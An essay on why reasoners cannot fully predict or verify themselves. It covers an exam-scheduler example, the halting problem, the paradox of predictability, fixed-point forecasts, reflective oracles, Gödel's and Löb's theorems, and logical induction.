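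The formula comes from understanding why the scheduler gets stuck, and that understanding also helps when the list changes. If one student takes both Danish and Art, Danish can no longer go into slot 1. The number of ways to arrange the original ten language exams then falls by a third, and so does the number of failed attempts to place Zoology, from 177,147 to 118,098.

There may be no similar shortcut for predicting the timetable itself for every list. Placing exams in three slots is the same problem as colouring a map or network with three colours, and it belongs to a large group of problems called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of these problems would lead to fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A method that always predicted the scheduler's output quickly would be such a method, because it would also show whether a timetable exists.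 Their conjecture is about how running times grow as lists get longer, so it does not rule out quick predictions for most of the lists a university uses.

A predictor can also avoid the halting theorem by sometimes declining to answer. It could run a program for a million steps and answer "stops" if the program stops, "runs on" if it detects a repeated state, and "unknown" otherwise. This predictor is never wrong, although it may answer "unknown" very often. Contrary cannot make it wrong, because "unknown" is compatible with whatever Contrary does.

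The theorems also don't rule out forecasts that are only probably right. A scheduler that correctly estimates its running time on 95 of the next 100 lists contradicts neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's. Wolpert found a limit on probable accuracy for two devices inferring each other. He used a scale on which 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. If each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other's, the product of their scores cannot exceed 1/4. Both can score 1/2, but it follows from his formulas that if one is always right, the other can do no better than chance. This limit applies to mutual prediction, so it does not restrict how well the scheduler can forecast its own running time.

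Reconstructing a finished run is easier than predicting it, because the simulation no longer has to finish before the run does. Wolpert's theorem implies that no recorder can correctly answer every question about the past, but the scheduler can still answer ordinary questions about an earlier run. If it saves its whole state to an external disk once a second, the saved states for the 27-second run take up about 27 megabytes. To find out what was in cell 6809 at any step, the scheduler can load the last state saved before that step and rerun from there, which takes at most a million steps, or one second.

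## When a prediction changes what it predicts

People usually forecast their own behaviour in order to act on the forecast, and acting on it can make it false. Suppose the university changes the exam scheduler so that it calculates its running time from the formula before each run and, if the answer is more than a minute, switches from alphabetical order to the ordering that needs no backtracking. Given forty language exams, the program forecasts a run of 170 million years, switches its ordering and finishes in under a second, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of under a second would also be wrong, because the program would then keep to alphabetical order and run for 170 million years. Under this rule, no forecast of the running time for these exams can be correct.

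The scheduler can avoid the problem by making two conditional forecasts, 170 million years in alphabetical order and under a second in the other. Both are true whichever order it uses, and together they give it enough information to choose, but they do not settle which order it will use. People have the same difficulty with their own choices. A student who expects to miss a deadline may work harder as a result and meet it.

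### A forecast one would be wrong to believe

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay imagined an observer who knows every detail of a man's brain and everything that could affect it. The observer calculates whether the man will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If the brain is deterministic and the observer keeps quiet, the forecast can be accurate. If he shows it to the man, it becomes "merely an invitation to choose how to act". Reading the forecast changes the man's brain, so it is no longer in the state from which the observer calculated. If the observer adjusts the forecast to allow for this change, he must also allow for the effect of the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

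Once a sneeze is far enough along, the person about to sneeze can't stop it, even after hearing it predicted. MacKay thought this separates involuntary acts from voluntary ones, whether or not the brain is deterministic.

In his talk *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) accepted that an observer can sometimes allow for the effect of a forecast. A person's breathing may change when they read a description of it, but a scientist could calculate the change beforehand and write a description that becomes correct when the person reads it. MacKay denied that this could work for the part of the brain that takes in the description, since that part would already have to be in the state that the description was going to produce. The person would therefore be wrong to believe a detailed account of that part of their brain, however accurate it was while hidden from them. MacKay concluded that such an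 account is valid for onlookers but is not "the truth", which he took to be something that anyone would be right to believe. He thought the person would be right to believe that they have a decision to make, and that nobody will make it if they do not.

A member of the audience, Major C. W. Hume, suggested a trick. The scientist might calculate that if he says "porridge", the man will choose prunes out of cussedness. He could then write down "prunes" and say "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the written forecast would lose its validity if the man saw it. Hume's trick still shows that a scientist can correctly predict the choice of a man who hears a forecast, as long as the forecast he hears differs from the one written down.

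The regress is less of an obstacle than MacKay supposed. A man who loves porridge and does not mind being predictable will still eat porridge after hearing a forecast that he will, even though hearing it has changed his brain. MacKay had another argument that does not depend on the regress. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he asked which claims command "unconditional assent", meaning assent to which a person is committed, like it or not, once he accepts the theory and the data. The date of the next eclipse is such a claim for anyone who accepts the astronomy. The forecast "porridge" fails this standard if disbelieving it would lead the man to choose prunes, because he would then not be mistaken in disbelieving it.

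Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object that MacKay's notion of truth is implausible. It implies that no statement about a future human action is true or false, simply because earlier events, including someone hearing the statement, can affect the action. They are right about truth, but MacKay's point about belief still holds. "He will eat porridge if nobody tells him so" can be true for everyone, including the man himself, who may accept it and then eat prunes. But he has no forecast that he must accept before he has made up his mind.

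### The contrarian

The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), took the difficulty further by imagining a person whose main aim is to avoid being predicted. Nobody tells him the forecast, but he has the same information as the predictor, so he repeats the calculation and does something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could predict the person's choice, even in principle.

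David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument requires the contrarian to have enough time to finish his calculation, but that the predictor needs enough time too, and the two cannot both have it. The predictor has to work out the result of the contrarian's calculation, while the contrarian is calculating what the predictor will conclude, so each has to finish before the other.

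There is no such race if the predictor has to announce its forecast by a deadline. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when fed "red". In Takács's version, the predictor must press one of two coloured buttons at 11:59, and the box lights the bulb of the other colour at noon. Even if the predictor knows every law of physics, the state of every particle and the wiring of the box, and calculates for as long as it likes before 11:59, it will be wrong. The box needs only a simple circuit, so the ability to defy predictions is not evidence of free will.

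The scheduler with its precaution is such a box, although nobody designed it to be contrary. A forecast of a long run triggers the precaution, which makes the run short. Many useful warnings also prevent what they predict.

### Why determinism survives the paradox

A predictor who knows everything about a deterministic world can still fail to foresee which bulb will light. Rummens and Cuypers explain this by counting equations. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the action, each either 0 or 1. Both are physical events, so the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature fix their values. An observer outside the universe can read off both values and set its own prediction, *P*\*, equal to *A*. This is possible because *P*\* is not an event in the universe and has no value until the observer gives it one.

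The embedded predictor has to make its announced prediction, *P*, equal to what the system does, *A*. This requirement adds a third equation to two that already determine both unknowns, so it may or may not hold. When the system reacts to the announcement, *A* = *f*(*P*), where *f* describes the reaction, and the predictor needs a value of *P* that satisfies *P* = *f*(*P*). If the system always does what is predicted, every value works. The contrary box does the opposite of what is predicted, so *f*(*P*) = 1 − *P*, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies *P* = 1 − *P*.

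Suppose that 0 stands for red and 1 for green, and that the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Then the predictor prints 0 and the box flashes green. The outside observer foresees both events. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the predictor can too, because it knows its own default and the wiring of the box. But it cannot print the right answer, because printing 1 would make the box flash red. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens 2022), a later paper, describes this in terms of memory. The predictor may have calculated and stored the correct answer, but it is "stuck with" an answer that it cannot reveal without making it false.

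Scriven overlooked this difference. He argued that if the contrarian defeats every prediction, the available information must either imply a false prediction or imply none. Rummens and Cuypers answer that information can imply an outcome even if a particular predictor cannot announce the outcome without changing it. They add that the contrarian cannot thwart the outside observer, because to defy *P*\* he would have to do the opposite of what he does.

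The problem doesn't arise in practice for most predictions, because they have a negligible effect on what they predict. In Rummens and Cuypers's example, an astronomer can forecast Jupiter's position without allowing for the gravitational pull of her own calculations, though she could never remove that effect completely. Forecasts of elections or share prices, however, can have large effects on what they forecast.

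Ismael asks whether determinism ever implied that a predictor inside the universe could know enough to predict what will happen. In Newton's physics, a list of past events doesn't guarantee what will happen next unless we add that the list is complete, because an object not on the list could exert a force that changes the result. Nobody inside the universe can establish that the list is complete by collecting more events. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. Some of what will affect a place tomorrow is too far away for any signal from it to have arrived today, so nobody there can gather everything that fixes tomorrow's events.

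Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that limits on what predictors can know have nothing to do with the paradox. This is a fair criticism of Ismael's first argument, which shows why there can be no Laplacean intellect inside the universe but doesn't explain the box, since the box defeats a predictor with complete information just as easily. Ismael's second argument does explain the box. Every way the predictor could calculate the colour depends on the prediction it is about to make, so the prediction interferes with the event. Syrakos reaches much the same conclusion, that one cannot predict a thing correctly while acting to disprove one's own prediction.

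### Two attempts to draw a stronger conclusion

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers holds that the root of the paradox is logical. According to Takács, he argues in *The Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox arises even if the predictor reveals nothing and is outside the universe. An outside predictor that uses a step-by-step method also fails if some system in the universe can run the same method and do the opposite of the result. On this view, the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof about halting.

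Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but argues that not all cases are like it, because anyone who knows the predictor's default can work out what the contrary box will do. Syrakos adds that the halting problem concerns what a program may do over unlimited time, but the box flashes at a set time.

Gijsbers's argument still partly holds despite Syrakos's objection, because the time-limited diagonal argument defeats forecasters even when there is a deadline. But it defeats only the forecaster that the program consults, and another forecaster with enough time can get the answer right. Gijsbers has therefore identified a limit on methods, while the box imposes a limit on announcements. Neither limit makes the outcome unpredictable to everyone.

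Takács (2025) draws the strongest conclusion, that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism" without relying on quantum mechanics. Takács imagines a man whose brain is deterministic. A computer with all the relevant data calculates his next decision and displays it to him. This new information changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes it. Displaying a new calculation would change his brain again. Takács infers that no physical agent can predict its own decisions with certainty, and that scientific determinism is therefore false.

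The inference has a gap at the first step, because a change in Peter's brain need not change his decision, as the porridge lover shows. Takács says only that the prediction "can" become obsolete. The argument would need to show that, for some decision, no announced prediction could come true. The contrary box is such a case, but only because somebody built it to be contrary.

Even with that repaired, the paradox refutes determinism only on Takács's definition, which equates scientific determinism with the possibility of calculating every event in advance. The usual definition is that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at later times. The contrary box satisfies this definition. Takács defends his own partly because people intuitively think of free will as involving acts that no predictor could calculate. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia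 of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, people are alarmed by the idea that states of the world in the distant past determine everything they do, whether or not any demon can predict it.

Rummens and Cuypers also deny that unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for freedom. A machine can act contrary to a prediction without being free. If someone correctly predicts that a man will help his neighbour mend a shed, and he helps because he sees no good reason not to, the prediction has not made him any less free.

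### Forecasts that stay true when announced

The equation *P* = 1 − *P* has no solution if *P* must be 0 or 1, but it has one if *P* can be a probability. Let *g*(*p*) be the chance that a woman goes to a party after hearing that the chance is *p*. If higher forecasts make her less likely to go, so that *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, then a forecast of 90% makes the true chance 10%. A forecast of 50% makes the true chance 50%. This is a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct after the predicted system has learned of it and reacted.

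A forecaster who keeps correcting the announcement may never find the fixed point. If the first announcement is 90%, the correction gives 10%, the next gives 90% again, and the cycle never ends, much as MacKay feared. The forecaster can instead find the fixed point directly by solving the equation *g*(*p*) = *p*.

In 1954, Herbert Simon applied this idea to elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani applied it to economic forecasts. Suppose that 55% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll, and that some voters move to whichever side seems to be losing. If publishing a forecast of *p* makes her share 0.65 − 0.2*p*, then publishing 55% makes her share 54%, and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 54.2% makes her share 54.2%, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. The pollster can therefore publish a correct forecast, but it differs from the one that would be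 correct if kept private.

Such a forecast exists whenever *g* is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Consider the difference *g*(*p*) − *p* as *p* goes from 0 to 1:

1. At *p* = 0 the difference is at least 0, because a probability cannot be negative.
2. At *p* = 1 the difference is at most 0, because a probability cannot be greater than 1.
3. A quantity that changes without jumps from at least 0 to at most 0 must equal 0 somewhere, and there *g*(*p*) = *p*.

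Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once. The result guarantees that a correct announcement exists, but to find it, the forecaster must still know how people will react.

There can also be more than one accurate forecast. If the woman tends to do what people expect of her, her reaction might be *g*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then each be accurate if she were told them. Someone who knew everything about her reactions would still have to pick one of these forecasts, and the choice would influence whether she goes.

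If the reaction has a jump, there may be no fixed point. Suppose the woman is certain to go to the party when the announced chance is 50% or less, and to stay home when it is higher. The true chance is then always 0% or 100%, but announcing 0% makes it 100%, and announcing 100% makes it 0%. The scheduler's one-minute rule has the same kind of jump, which is why no forecast of its running time could be right.

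Randomising the announcement can restore a solution. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this method in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions an ordinary program may be unable to answer. Theirs takes a program and a number, and answers whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is greater than that number. If the program always finishes, the oracle must answer "yes" when the chance is greater and "no" when it is smaller, but it may answer at random when the two are equal.

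Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let *q* be the chance that the oracle answers "yes", so the program outputs 1 with chance 1 − *q*. If 1 − *q* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", and the chance of outputting 1 would be 0. If 1 − *q* were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no", and the chance would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be 1/2.

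Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for every program at once, including programs that consult the oracle about themselves or one another. Their proof uses a theorem related to Brouwer's that handles jumps by filling them in with random mixtures. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that a program can approach one through successive guesses, though it can never determine how close it is.

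The oracle succeeds because its question is about the contrary program's chances, whereas the predictor in front of the box had to predict which bulb would light next. Whenever the oracle answers "yes", the program outputs 0, and whenever it answers "no", the program outputs 1. The oracle's answers are consistent with the program's chances but don't help predict its next output. A predictor who pressed the red and green buttons at random would also be wrong every day at noon, although someone who knew of the habit could correctly say that each bulb has an even chance.

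### Odds on one's own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is still deciding between porridge and prunes can assign a probability to choosing porridge. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that she cannot, at least while she is deliberating, a view Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One of their arguments is about betting. Many theorists measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the most she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose the woman would pay up to a dollar to have prunes instead of porridge, and someone offers her a bet that costs $6 and pays $10 if she chooses porridge. She should take the bet and eat the porridge, because she gains $4 and gives up prunes, which are worth only $1 more to her. She should accept at any price below $9. The price she would pay therefore depends on how much she prefers prunes, not on how likely she thought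 she was to choose porridge.

Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless, since a person chooses by comparing what would follow from each option, however likely she is to take it. Levi worried that someone who is certain she will choose rationally, and who knows which option is best, would be certain what she will do. The other options would then no longer be open to her, so she would have nothing to decide.

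James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, both writing in 2002, and Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), defended self-prediction against arguments of this kind. The betting argument seems to prove only that bets are a bad measure of what someone expects to do, because offering the bet changes the choice, just as announcing a forecast can. The woman may have had an opinion about what she would have for breakfast before anyone offered her a bet. She may also need that opinion to decide, for example, whether to buy milk on the way home tonight. A student deciding whether to buy a daffodil for charity could reasonably consider that many students who expect to buy one never do.

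Levi's worry is harder to dismiss, but it applies only when someone is certain what she will choose. Someone who thinks she is 95% likely to choose porridge still has two options and can still ask which is better. However, thinking that he will probably have another drink does not give a man a reason to have it. The defenders of self-prediction therefore have the better case, as long as the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1 and the person does not treat them as a reason for choosing.

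Ismael explains that forecasts of one's own decisions are nevertheless peculiar, because whatever a person decides becomes the true answer to "What will I decide?" Similarly, if someone asks a machine "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be correct. Because the person cannot get the answer wrong, she is free to choose the one whose consequences she prefers. Ismael points out that a quick simulation of her own brain would not take the decision away from her, because she could treat its result as one more piece of information and act against it.

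But an agent may not do what it has decided to do. In Ismael's examples, a decision to raise one's hand a second from now almost guarantees that the hand will go up, while a decision about how much to exercise this month is a much weaker guarantee. As a rough rule, Ismael recommends treating the decision as free and then estimating how likely one is to act on it.

Elizabeth Anscombe had distinguished intentions from predictions more sharply in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, which the speaker supports with evidence, such as how her stomach feels. "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker supports with reasons for walking. Anscombe held that people can know what they are doing or going to do without observing themselves or collecting evidence.

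Her best-known illustration is a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the purchases, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match them because the man picked up the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did. An intention can therefore fail without being a bad forecast, because it was not an attempt to infer the future from evidence.

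This describes well what it is like to make up one's mind, but other people often need the forecast too. The psychology students who finished their theses late may have fully intended to follow their plans, and Anscombe could say that the error was in their performance. But a department that had to book examiners would still have done better to ask how long earlier students had taken, and so would the students when they booked their holidays.

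Once the exam scheduler has chosen an ordering, it will use that ordering unless the hardware fails. It can therefore work out how long the run will take and safely announce the answer, provided that its rules do not let it reconsider the ordering in response to the announcement.

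## What a reasoner can establish about its own beliefs

When the scheduler uses a formula to report its running time, the report is only as reliable as the reasoning behind the formula. A careful reasoner might therefore want to prove that its own rules never lead it to a false conclusion. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a large class of reasoners cannot prove even the weaker claim that their rules are free of contradiction.

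### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's theorems are about *formal systems*, which have a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving theorems from them, so that a program can check whether a text is a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves everything.

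Numbers can encode text, as they do in a computer. Gödel used such a code to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when a given formal system does not prove G. If the system proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, because checking a proof is a finite computation and the system can prove the result of any finite computation. But the statement that it proves G amounts to the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. The first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, is that every consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has some statement that it can neither prove nor disprove.

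The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside the system. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the essential step is to prove within the system that if the system is consistent, then G holds. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which only an inconsistent system can do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

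Someone who doubted a system would learn nothing from its proof of its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including the claim that it is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

Even for a single question, a reasoner may be unable to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do, and nobody knows whether it is true. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

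In general, if a system T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. One derivation uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to the axioms of T, and call the new system U. Since U proves that φ is false, it also proves, by step 1, that T does not prove φ.
3. If the axioms of U led to a contradiction, T could prove φ by assuming that φ is false and deriving that contradiction. U can follow this reasoning, so from "T does not prove φ" it infers that U is consistent.
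4. U has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem U is inconsistent. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, which gives T a proof of φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", then "if T proves φ, then φ" amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem reduces to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy paraphrase Löb's theorem as the claim that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

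Suppose the university lets the scheduler change its ordering rule if it first proves, in Peano arithmetic, that the new rule is safe, meaning that it always gives valid timetables. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the proof is about the rule. But suppose the scheduler is to hand over to a new version that will make further changes under the same condition. To approve this in advance, the scheduler would have to prove that any change the new version proves safe really is safe. If both versions use Peano arithmetic, then by Löb's theorem the scheduler can prove this only if it can already prove every possible change safe, including the unsafe ones.

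The scheduler could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each handover would produce a weaker reasoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents this as a problem for AI systems that build their own successors. The problem arises only if the scheduler requires a proof. A designer could instead instruct it to accept any version with the same axioms, much as people rely on arithmetic without proving it consistent.

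### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to consistent systems whose axioms a program can list and which have enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. They don't apply to some weaker systems. The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent ones that prove their own consistency but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

A system to which the theorems apply can still contain a full list of its own axioms. Whenever it proves a statement, it can also prove that it has a proof of that statement. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) lists this among the standard conditions for describing proof within arithmetic. A consistent system can also prove that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a thousand symbols, because there are only finitely many such texts to check.

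A stronger system can also prove that a weaker one is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes how logicians strengthen Peano arithmetic by adding the axiom that it is consistent, or a *reflection principle*, which expresses part of the claim that its theorems are true. The stronger system can then prove in a single line that the original is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies this to a growing series of systems and concludes that none of them can verify itself without restriction. A reasoner can therefore endorse its earlier self's reasoning, but each time it needs a new assumption that its earlier self could not have proved.

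### Gödel and the human mind

The argument from Gödel's theorem that no mind can understand itself works only if the mind is a consistent formal system, which is doubtful. People hold contradictory beliefs without going on to believe everything, and they give up principles that cause trouble.

Even if someone's mathematical reasoning matched a formal system, the theorem would imply only that she could not use that reasoning to prove its own consistency. She could still find out that she underestimates how long her thesis will take, explain why, and correct her next estimate. A mathematician's confidence in Peano arithmetic comes from thinking that its axioms are true of the whole numbers and from a long history of use in which no one has found a contradiction, not from a proof within Peano arithmetic.

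The theorem does rule out one kind of complete prediction. A program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another and stop if it ever prints "0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program never stops, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A reasoner that uses this program as its theorem prover therefore cannot prove that it will never print "0 = 1", though most mathematicians would correctly predict that it won't.

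According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that the human mind is not a computer. For any consistent machine that does arithmetic, he argued, there is a sentence G that the machine cannot prove but that a person can see to be true. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* notes that the debate is usually about an idealised mind without human limitations.

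The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the person has shown only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that too. To know that G is true, she must know that the machine is consistent, and she may have no way to know this about a machine complicated enough to produce all of her mathematics.

Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that Lucas's argument leaves open the possibility that a person is a machine but cannot know which one. This possibility matters more for self-understanding than Lucas's own conclusion. Someone might have a complete printout of the program that produces her mathematics but still be unable to prove that everything it produces is true.

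### A sentence about one's own probability

Most useful beliefs are not proved, so a reasoner might instead try to assign accurate probabilities, including to statements about its own probabilities. Exact knowledge of its own probabilities also leads to a contradiction.

Let H be the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below one half". Gödel's method of coding makes it possible to write such a sentence. Suppose the reasoner always knows its own probabilities exactly, so that if its probability for a sentence is below one half, it is certain of that, and if not, it is certain of that instead. There are two cases:

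1. If its probability for H is below one half, it is certain that this is so. But that is just what H states, so its probability for H is 1, which is not below one half.
2. If its probability for H is one half or more, it is certain that H is false. Its probability for H is then 0, which is below one half.

Every probability for H leads to the contradiction because of the jump at one half, as with the woman who was certain to go to the party only if the announced chance was 50% or less.

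Alfred Tarski proved that a language with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it could then express "this sentence is not true". At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that such a language can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities, as long as it allows a tiny margin of error. They released a draft paper about the result in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

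Write P for the reasoner's actual probabilities. The condition they imposed is that, for all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

If the probability a reasoner assigns to a sentence lies strictly between two limits, the reasoner is certain that it does. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.5." If P(H) were 0.4, it would lie strictly between 0.3 and 0.5, so the reasoner would be certain that H is true, and P(H) would have to be 1. If P(H) were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that H is false, and P(H) would have to be 0. If P(H) is exactly 0.5, the reasoner is certain that P(H) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around 0.5. But it can be uncertain whether P(H) is below 0.5, because 0.5 does not lie strictly between 0.5 and any other number. It can therefore assign a probability of 0.5 to P(H) being slightly below 0.5, which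 is the probability H should have.

The *Walkthrough of definability of truth* shows that the same reasoning works for any threshold *p* above 0, and that the only possible answer is then *p*. Yudkowsky writes that with a threshold of 30%, the reasoner thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly over. In the comments, one of the paper's authors called the loss of exactness modest and compared it to how he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes code.

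The result has other limitations. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem, like the one behind reflective oracles, to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that this gives no way to compute them. They also had not shown that the result solved the problem of approving a successor.

A limit similar to Gödel's also reappears. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a reasoner whose probabilities are coherent and meet the 2013 condition must give zero probability to the claim that they have both properties. The reasoner can be right about each of its probabilities, within the tolerance, but it cannot believe that it is right about all of them.

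Löb's theorem stops a reasoner from proving that everything it proves is true. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that it should be able to adopt a weaker principle, that everything it proves has probability 1. This principle is weaker because, in the paper's theory, a sentence with probability 1 may still be false.

### Beliefs as market prices

Even without self-referring sentences, a reasoner that needs time to think cannot follow the usual laws of probability. By those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth, it implies that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, if that is true. The reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. Applying these laws to a reasoner therefore means assuming that it sees every consequence of a fact immediately,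 an assumption Turing called a fallacy.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these laws with a weaker requirement and presents a program that meets it. The paper treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner then thinks the sentence is 30% likely and will buy or sell the share at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

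Traders can profit from mistakes in the prices. If the market kept charging 60 cents for sentences that the prover later confirmed, a trader could buy one each day and eventually gain 40 cents on each. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if a program can compute its trades for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

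Garrabrant and colleagues' program merges all the efficient traders into one, giving each a fixed budget and each successive trader a smaller weight. On day *n*, it searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided the traders respond continuously to prices. The merged trader can never gain more than a dollar in total, so none of its members can exploit the market.

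This requirement alone makes the reasoner learn patterns before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose that on day *n* the market prices the sentence "The scheduler's formula gives the right number of attempts for *n* language exams". Each of these sentences can be proved by running the scheduler to the end. A trader that bought them cheaply would eventually profit from each, so the price on day *n* must approach $1 as *n* grows, even though the runs soon take millions of years. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

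### Self-knowledge and self-trust

A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices, such as "On day *n*, my price for φ is between 60 and 70 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, as *n* grows, the price of such a sentence on day *n* approaches $1 when it is true and $0 when it is false. The guarantee does not cover cases where the price for φ falls in a margin around 60 or 70 cents that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. As in the 2013 result, the reasoner has to give up exactness at the boundary.

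The market deals with the self-referring sentence in much the same way. Suppose the sentence for day *n* is "My price on day *n* is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If it were clearly above, they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 50 cents and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

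Logical inductors also come to trust the axioms they reason from, within the limits of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent and *f* is any computable function, however fast it grows. For large enough *n*, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic gives a probability close to 1 on day *n* to "no contradiction has a proof of *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer". But its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not converge to 1 or 0, because the axioms prove neither that sentence nor its negation.

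No program could assign every arithmetical sentence its true value. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that a probability function that did so would not be definable in arithmetic. Since every program's output is definable in arithmetic, no program can compute such a function.

A logical inductor's price for a sentence today approaches the price it expects to assign on a later day, so the inductor does not believe something now while expecting to doubt it tomorrow. A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its future beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that expects to discover tomorrow whether φ is true and then to believe the opposite. If it thinks today that φ is 50% likely, its expected probability for tomorrow is also 50%, even though it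 expects tomorrow's belief to be wrong.

Logical inductors also have a stronger property. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give φ a probability above 95%, it would now give φ a probability of at least about 95%. The exact version fails for the sentence "My probability for this sentence tomorrow will be below one half". If the reasoner learned that tomorrow's probability would be one half or more, it should conclude at once that the sentence is false. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the reasoner learn tomorrow's probability only approximately.

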